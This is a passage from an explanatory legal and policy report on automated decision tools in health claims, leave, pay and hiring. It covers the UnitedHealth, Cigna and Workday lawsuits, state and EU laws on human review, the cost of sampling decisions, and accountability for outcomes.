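### The suits against UnitedHealth and Cigna

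The best-known lawsuit over an AI claims tool concerns Medicare Advantage, the private health plans for older Americans, so the ERISA procedure does not apply. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and others sued in Minnesota in November 2023, alleging that the company let a tool called nH Predict override doctors' judgment. The tool estimates the length of a patient's stay from a database of about six million other patients.

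*No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, from HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, summarises figures from the complaint and internal documents. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth set a target for 2023 to keep stays within 1 percent of the tool's prediction, and staff who missed it risked discipline. The complaint also alleges that patients won about 90 percent of appeals but only 0.2 percent of patients appealed.

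The first figure covers only refusals that patients appealed, so it is not the "90 percent error rate" reported in social media posts. Out of 100,000 refusals, these rates would give 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The patients who appealed probably had stronger cases than the rest, and nobody has tested the other 99,800 refusals. The random-sample check described earlier would give the real error rate. The figures show that even an excellent appeal process achieves little if hardly anyone uses it. Across all Medicare Advantage plans, insurers refused 3.2 million requests in 2023, patients appealed about 12 percent of them, and more than 80 percent of those appeals succeeded.

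UnitedHealth has said that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions and only helps staff and families plan care, and that the suit has no merit. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim let the breach of contract claims proceed because they rest on the company's own promises about who would decide. In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to disclose how it built nH Predict and whether it meant the tool to replace doctors. The court has not yet decided whether the case can go ahead as a class action. According to Holland & Knight (2026), Medicare's guidance lets these plans use AI to assist with approvals if the tool accounts for the patient's individual condition.

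The Cigna case is closer to employment, because many of the patients had cover through their jobs. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported in ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* that a system called PxDx compared diagnoses with procedures and sent mismatches to company doctors, who rejected them in batches without opening the patients' files. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor told them. The doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

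Cigna replied that PxDx is a simple tool that checks the codes on common, low-cost procedures and speeds up payment to doctors. It also said the tool runs after treatment, so nobody goes without care. The timing is a fair distinction from Lokken's case, though patients may still have to pay the bill. In March 2025 the judge let part of the case go ahead, including the argument that the plans had promised a decision by a medical director. On 30 October 2026 the patients asked the court to approve a class of 3 million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*).

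Both cases depend partly on promises in the plan documents, so an employer that lets software make the first decision should check whether its own documents still say that a doctor makes it.

### The employer's duty when it chooses a vendor

ERISA requires those who run a plan to act prudently and solely in the interest of its members. An employer must meet this duty when choosing a vendor and must keep monitoring the vendor afterwards. Benefits Law Advisor's *Harnessing AI Under ERISA* (2025) applies the same duties to AI in retirement and health plans.

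A prudent employer would ask how often appeals reverse the tool's refusals, and would have an independent clinician check a sample of refusals that nobody appealed. It should also ask how the vendor earns its fee. If a claims administrator keeps 20 percent of what it saves the plan, refusing a $30,000 operation earns it $6,000. The rule against rewarding staff for refusals does not clearly cover such a contract, but an employer would struggle to defend the arrangement as solely in the members' interest.

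The Labor Department does not appear to have issued guidance on AI in benefit claims in 2025 or 2026. Foley & Lardner's *Cybersecurity in the Age of AI* explains that the department's 2021 cybersecurity guidance, expressly extended to all benefit plans in 2024, covers some of the risks of giving a vendor members' data. Detailed rules seem unlikely soon. Daniel Aronowitz, the official in charge of benefits, wants to restore discretion to the people who run plans, according to the International Foundation of Employee Benefit Plans' *The Latest DOL Developments Impacting Benefits*.

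### Leave and accommodation

The claims regulation does not usually cover requests for time off, which fall under other laws. The Family and Medical Leave Act gives eligible workers up to 12 weeks of unpaid leave a year for reasons such as a serious illness. If the time records are right, software does well at tasks such as checking whether a worker worked the required 1,250 hours in the previous year. It does worse at tasks that depend on interpreting what someone meant.

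Suppose a warehouse dismisses workers who get eight attendance points in a year, and an app adds a point for each unplanned absence. One worker has approved leave for Crohn's disease, a bowel condition that flares up without warning. The app offers only "sick" and "personal" as reasons, so each time she chooses "sick" and types "Crohn's again" in the comment box. After eight flare-ups, the system drafts a dismissal letter. Each point was unlawful, because her comments were enough to link the absences to her approved leave. A worker asking for leave for the first time need not mention the Family and Medical Leave Act.

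Automatically refusing incomplete forms is also risky. A worker normally has at least 15 days to return a medical certificate, and if it is incomplete, the employer must specify in writing what is missing and allow seven more days. A program that closes the request on day 15 because one box is blank breaks this rule. The Labor Department warned in an April 2024 bulletin that an automated leave system without responsible human oversight could repeat the same violation across a whole workforce. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the bulletin, but the leave rules have not changed.

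The Americans with Disabilities Act requires employers to make reasonable accommodations for a disability unless this would cause undue hardship. Whether an accommodation is reasonable depends on the person, the job and the cost, and federal regulations describe an informal conversation in which the employer and worker look for one. Extra leave can itself be an accommodation, so a worker who has used up her 12 weeks of federal family and medical leave may still have a right to more. Fixed attendance rules led to disability claims long before employers used AI. In 2011 Verizon agreed to pay $20 million to settle a federal suit alleging that its "no fault" attendance plans had punished workers for absences caused by their disabilities.

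Article 22 of the EU's GDPR forbids solely automated decisions based on health data, even where one of its ordinary exceptions applies, unless the person explicitly consents or a law permits them for reasons of substantial public interest. Employers can seldom rely on consent, because workers are rarely free to refuse. In *Ruiz Conejero* (2018), the EU Court of Justice held that a Spanish law allowing dismissal for repeated short absences could discriminate against disabled workers if it went further than necessary.

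An employer can still automate much of this work. Software can calculate the leave a worker has left, send forms and reminders, and approve clear requests. It should hold every attendance point until a person has read the reason given for the absence, and pass any request it would refuse to someone who can ask the worker questions.

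## Deciding how much to automate and who is accountable

Software can approve clear leave requests, and a person can handle the ones it would refuse. This division of work suits most pay and personnel tasks. An employer can let software run a step on its own while people watch the totals and logs, have people check a random sample plus every adverse or unusual case, or have a person decide every case. A step needs closer checking if a mistake would hurt the worker, be hard to undo or get past an automatic check. The law also sets a minimum level of human review for some steps.

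| Task | Level | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Address change | Unattended, with a confirmation to the employee | Colorado excludes narrow data processing that infers nothing about the person |
| Change of bank account | A person every time | Payroll practice: a phone call and a second approver |
| Payroll calculation | Unattended, with checks on unusual pay slips | Auditors can rely on a tested program that has not changed |
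| Release of the payroll | A person every time | Separation of duties |
| Raises and bonuses | A sample, plus every adverse or flagged case | Most laws allow this; the GDPR may not |
| Approval of a claim or leave request | Unattended, with a sample | State limits on AI in health claims apply to refusals |
| Refusal of a health claim on medical grounds | A clinician every time | State insurance laws; federal rules require a fresh reviewer only on appeal |
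| Rejection of a job applicant | EU: a person, with few exceptions. US: a sample, plus review on request | GDPR; Colorado's SB 26-189 |
| Discipline or dismissal | A person every time | SB 947 in California; GDPR; Platform Work Directive |

Employers should decide how much to automate for each step rather than for each program, because one program often performs several steps. Even an address change can involve a harder step. If a worker moves from Oregon to California, her taxes and some of her rights change, so the software should pass moves across a border to a person.

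The EU's AI Act does not require a person to approve every output of a high-risk employment tool. Article 14 ties the amount of oversight to the system's risks, autonomy and context, so reviewing a sample of outputs may be enough once the duty applies in December 2027.

### What checking costs

If a company makes 10,000 pay decisions a year and a proper review takes 12 minutes, reviewing them all takes 2,000 hours. If 1,500 of the decisions are adverse or flagged by the company's rules, it could instead review those plus a random 5 percent of the other 8,500 (425 decisions), which takes 385 hours. At $50 an hour, the second plan saves $80,750 a year but leaves 8,075 decisions without human review.

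| Law | Does it allow the 8,075 unread decisions? |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Doubtful if a raise significantly affects the person |
| Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (UK) | Generally yes, with information and human intervention on request |
| California privacy regulations | Yes, with notice, if the tool works for its purpose and does not discriminate |
| SB 947 (California) | Yes, because ordinary raises are outside it; a punitive pay cut needs a person |
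| SB 26-189 (Colorado) | Yes, with notice before use, and with reasons and a chance of review after an adverse outcome |
| AI Act, from December 2027 | Probably, if trained overseers can spot problems and stop the system |

Article 22 of the GDPR covers favourable decisions as well as harmful ones. The company could argue that automation is necessary for the employment contract. The 2018 guidelines accepted a similar argument for an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications and cannot practically sift them by hand. A company that could review every raise with 2,000 hours of work would find it harder to prove that automation is necessary.

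The plan also depends on which decisions the company counts as adverse. The Colorado General Assembly's definition includes pay that is materially less favourable than what similar people receive, but only if the difference is likely to limit, delay, effectively deny or fundamentally alter an opportunity. A slightly smaller raise probably does not qualify. The decision to give the payroll clerk 1.5 percent could therefore go unread unless the company also flagged raises far below those of comparable colleagues and raises for anyone who had taken leave.

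Reviewers can use the random sample to estimate how many of the unread decisions may be wrong. Even if all 425 sampled raises were right, up to about 57 of the unread ones could still be wrong, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

The saving comes entirely from the 8,075 decisions that nobody reads. Suppose the tool's licence, a yearly bias audit, the notices and the record-keeping cost $60,000 together, which leaves $20,750 of the saving. If an ordinary raise takes 3 minutes to check rather than 12, skipping 8,075 of them saves only about $20,200, and the company loses money on the tool. It also loses money if cautious settings flag 5,000 decisions instead of 1,500, because reviews then take 1,050 hours and the saving before those costs falls to $47,500.

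Argento and colleagues raise a similar problem in Colorado, where an employer that has to run a parallel process for human review may find that automation is no longer worth its cost. They suggest the employer could reasonably argue that review is not "commercially reasonable", which would excuse it from offering one. That argument looks weak for this company, because it only has to review cases when people ask and the plan saves 1,615 hours.

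### How much checking firms say they want

Managers value human checking even for simple work. Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, surveyed 1,435 German firms and asked managers to imagine a lasting need for extra capacity. They randomly assigned managers to read about either standardised tasks, such as data maintenance, or complex tasks that need judgement, such as preparing individual recommendations. On a scale from 1 to 5, managers rated the importance of having a person critically review the AI's results at 4.32 for the standardised tasks and about 0.15 higher for the complex ones. Complexity had a larger effect on their willingness to use AI instead of hiring someone, lowering it by 0.54 points.

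The scenarios did not involve pay or dismissal, and managers could call review important without giving anything up. Their answers therefore help little in deciding which steps to run without human review. Managers at firms that already used more kinds of AI rated review slightly higher, so experience with the tools does not seem to have made them less cautious.

Software that does part of a manager's job is already common. ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026) cites a survey by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, in which 90 percent of managers in America, 79 percent in Europe and 40 percent in Japan reported at least one such tool at their firm. The tools include software that allocates work or tracks time, so these figures cover much more than pay and dismissal. Two-thirds of the managers were concerned about the effect on workers, particularly because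 it was unclear who was accountable for an incorrect decision.

### The manager who signs and the employer

Under American discrimination law, a manager who approves a wrong decision is seldom personally liable to the worker, because federal appeals courts have generally held that Title VII makes only the employer liable. Managers are more exposed under wage and benefits law. The Fair Labor Standards Act treats anyone who acts in the employer's interest towards an employee as an employer, and courts have held executives who control pay liable for unpaid wages. Under ERISA, people who run a benefit plan imprudently must personally cover the resulting losses. The clerk's manager would probably face only discipline from his employer.

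The employer is accountable for the decision whether it bought the tool, built it or hired an agency that uses one. *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that Colorado's October draft let an employer contract with a staffing firm for help with its duties. An employer that builds its own tools has no vendor to share the blame. ITPro reports that current and former staff have sued Meta, alleging that it used internal AI systems to score and rank employees for a large round of layoffs. They also allege that this disadvantaged people on maternity or disability leave. The court will have to decide whether these allegations are true.

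ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI, requires top management to assign responsibilities and authority in advance and to tell people about them. Its controls include defining AI roles, giving staff a way to report concerns, and dividing responsibilities among the company, its suppliers and its customers. Independent auditors can certify a company against the standard, but the certificate covers the management system and does not guarantee that the company pays people correctly.

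The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends that organisations document roles and lines of communication, define how people oversee AI systems, and make executives responsible for decisions about AI risk. Following it is voluntary, but a company that substantially does so has a defence under Texas's AI law.

Under their codes of conduct, professional bodies for personnel managers, including SHRM in the United States and the CIPD in Britain, expect members to take responsibility for their professional decisions. A personnel officer who blamed the software for a dismissal would be hard to defend under either code.

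None of these documents requires a named person for each automated decision, so the employer has to decide whom to name. For a raise tool, the employer could record who chose the tool and its inputs, who sets the flags and checks the sample, who approves each raise, and who can switch the tool off. In the clerk's case, the list would name the director who bought the tool as well as the manager.

### Mobley v. Workday

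The main American test of whether a vendor is liable is a lawsuit against Workday, whose software more than 11,500 organisations use for personnel, payroll and purchasing. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with disabilities, filed it in 2023. He says employers using Workday's screening tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs, sometimes within hours (Infobae, *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA*, 2026). Workday denies discriminating, and no court has decided whether it did.

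In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco let Mobley's claim of disparate impact proceed but dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination. According to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024), she held that a vendor can be independently liable as an employer's agent if the employer has delegated functions that employers traditionally perform, such as rejecting applicants. Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* quotes her reasoning that, on Mobley's account, the software "is not simply implementing in a rote way the criteria that employers set forth". A vendor whose program only applies an employer's own rule, such as requiring a driving licence, therefore faces less legal risk than one whose model decides which applicants look suitable.

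In May 2025 the judge in the Workday case allowed notice to be sent to other applicants who might have age discrimination claims. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* explains that they could then choose to join. Workday had warned that hundreds of millions of people might qualify, but the judge replied that a widespread allegation was no reason to withhold notice. More than 15,000 people had joined by October 2026.

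In June 2026 she also let most of the plaintiffs' new claims proceed, including some under Californian law by people who live and applied elsewhere. Their allegation that Workday designed and ran the screening from its Californian headquarters was enough at this early stage, as lawyers explain on Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. She refused to dismiss a claim that the software uses employment gaps as a proxy for disability or illness, according to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*.

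The dispute is now about whether the applicants can sue as a group. They asked for class status in September, arguing that the case is too expensive and complex for people to bring alone (Hoff's *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class* (2026)). On 10 November, Workday opposed the request and asked the judge to break up the group of 15,000. It argued that each customer configures the software differently and makes its own hiring decisions, and that nobody has shown the tools evaluated most of the applications. The judge plans to hold a hearing on class status in March 2027. If she breaks up the group, its members could still sue individually, Infobae reports.

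A rejected applicant could quote Workday's argument in a suit against an employer that uses its software. Employers that use such tools should keep a record of which features they switched on and with what settings. Workday says most of its customers never used the feature that compares an applicant's skills with a job advertisement. With such a record, some of those customers may be able to show that no software scored the applicant that way.

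### Colorado's division of fault

Under Colorado's SB 26-189, if a covered tool contributes to unlawful discrimination, the vendor and the employer are each liable according to their relative fault. The vendor can be liable if the employer used the tool as the vendor intended, documented or marketed it. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Summary of IT and AI Legislation*, the vendor is not liable if the employer used the tool in a way that the vendor neither intended nor advertised.

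Suppose a court awards a rejected applicant $100,000 and finds the vendor 70 percent at fault. The employer pays $30,000. If the vendor is bankrupt, the applicant may be unable to collect the other $70,000, because the act creates no general duty for each company to cover the other's share.

Vendors often use contracts to shift such losses to their customers. Argento and colleagues explain that the act voids clauses that make one party pay for the other's part in discrimination. A contract therefore cannot make the employer cover the vendor's $70,000 or the vendor cover the employer's $30,000. The ban does not apply if the employer used the tool in an unintended way and the vendor had met its duties to supply documentation. For example, an employer that ranked job applicants with software sold for ranking sales leads could still have to cover the vendor's costs.

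The EU has no comparable rule for dividing liability. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI liability directive in 2025, so national law largely determines how a European employer and its vendor share the cost of a claim.

### Enforcers and penalties

| Law | Who enforces it | Maximum fine or civil penalty | Can the worker sue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 947 (California) | Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors | $500 per violation | Not directly; perhaps under the Private Attorneys General Act |
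| California privacy regulations | State privacy agency and attorney general | About $2,700 per violation, or $8,000 if intentional | Not for breaches of these rules |
| SB 26-189 (Colorado) | Attorney general only | $20,000 per violation | Not under the act; discrimination suits remain possible |
| AI Act, high-risk duties | National authorities, from December 2027 | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Not under the act; anyone may complain to an authority |
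| GDPR, Article 22 | Data protection authorities | €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Yes, for compensation |

For small and medium-sized companies, the AI Act caps fines at the lower of the two amounts instead of the higher. Authorities usually impose fines far below the GDPR's maximum, such as the €5 million fine on Foodinho.

A Californian employer that dismissed 40 people without corroborating the software's output would face $20,000 in civil penalties, the same as Colorado's maximum for one violation. Until 1 January 2030, Colorado's attorney general must give employers 60 days to fix a curable violation before beginning an action, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. After that, the office can act without a warning.

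### Works councils and collective agreements

Workers' representatives can settle how a tool operates before it harms anyone, which regulators rarely do. Germany gives them the most power. Under its Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the agreement of the works council, which employees elect to represent them, before introducing technology that can monitor staff performance or behaviour. If they cannot agree, a conciliation board decides. The council can also call in an outside expert on AI at the employer's cost, and a dismissal is void if the employer did not consult the council first.

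The power has limits. In January 2024, Hamburg's labour court refused to block an employer's policy of letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts, because the employer could not see what they typed and so could not use the tool to monitor them. A pay-raise tool that reads performance data would clearly be different.

American unions can bargain over such tools, but only about one employee in ten belongs to a union. SB 947 lets employers and unions replace its rules with their own. National Law Review reports that the agreement must waive the law in clear and unambiguous terms, set wages and working conditions, and protect workers against algorithmic discrimination. A strong union could use the waiver to win more than the law offers, such as a joint panel for every dismissal. But the agreement doesn't have to provide any human review, so a weak union could trade that review away.

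SB 947 also forbids employers to use automated systems to predict which workers will exercise their legal rights, including rights under labour law such as joining a union, or to punish workers for exercising them.

### The dispute over how much to require

California's law took two attempts. State Senator Jerry McNerney's first bill, SB 7, passed in 2025 and covered hiring and promotion as well as discipline and dismissal. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October. HR Dive reports that he shared McNerney's concern about unregulated automated decisions but objected to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". Newsom also said that the bill failed to address misuse directly and that its restrictions might take away a useful way to reward high performers. He expected the state's privacy regulations to address some of the same issues.

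SB 947 met most of these objections. McNerney dropped SB 7's requirement to give workers and applicants notice before use, which Fisher Phillips' *California Set to Restrict AI Use in the Workplace* had described. The new law also leaves out hiring and promotion, and businesses won an exception for some aircraft, defence and space work under federal rules or contracts, according to CalMatters. The bill passed the Senate 28 to 10 and the Assembly 53 to 14, according to Sen. McNerney's office, despite opposition from a broad coalition of industry groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce.

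Newsom had a point about notices, because a worker who receives one for every scheduling program will soon stop reading them. But the privacy regulations he cited only partly replace what SB 7 would have required. They apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, and they let many employers skip the opt-out for pay tools.

Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce complained that Colorado had published no quantitative analysis of what its rules would cost businesses, and suggested delaying them all or at least phasing them in. The state adopted the rules on 19 November, six weeks before the act takes effect, which gives employers very little time to train reviewers and rewrite vendor contracts. However, employers have known the act's main duties since May, and the court order in xAI's lawsuit has in practice given them more time.

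Consumer and labour groups think the rules give employers too many ways to avoid responsibility. EPIC, a privacy group, called Colorado's draft a positive step but warned, with two other organisations, that companies could use some of its provisions to do so. Speakers at the state's October hearing also disagreed about whether to judge a human review by its independence and quality or by whether the reviewer changes the outcome, according to The Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026). Quality is the better test, provided the employer has measured it by planting errors and checking whether reviewers catch them.

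The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), which co-sponsored SB 947 with the Teamsters union, celebrated the law, but its president, Lorena Gonzalez, said "there is clearly still work to be done". Newsom signed several related bills on the same day, including one that bans employers from using AI surveillance to infer workers' emotions.

The clearest gap is that SB 947 and Colorado's act generally leave out gig workers. If a platform closes a driver's account in Los Angeles or Denver because of a fraud score, neither act gives the driver a right to have a person make that decision. California drivers can at least appeal a termination under a ballot measure voters approved in 2020. Estonia has written the Platform Work Directive into its law, so a person there must make the original decision.
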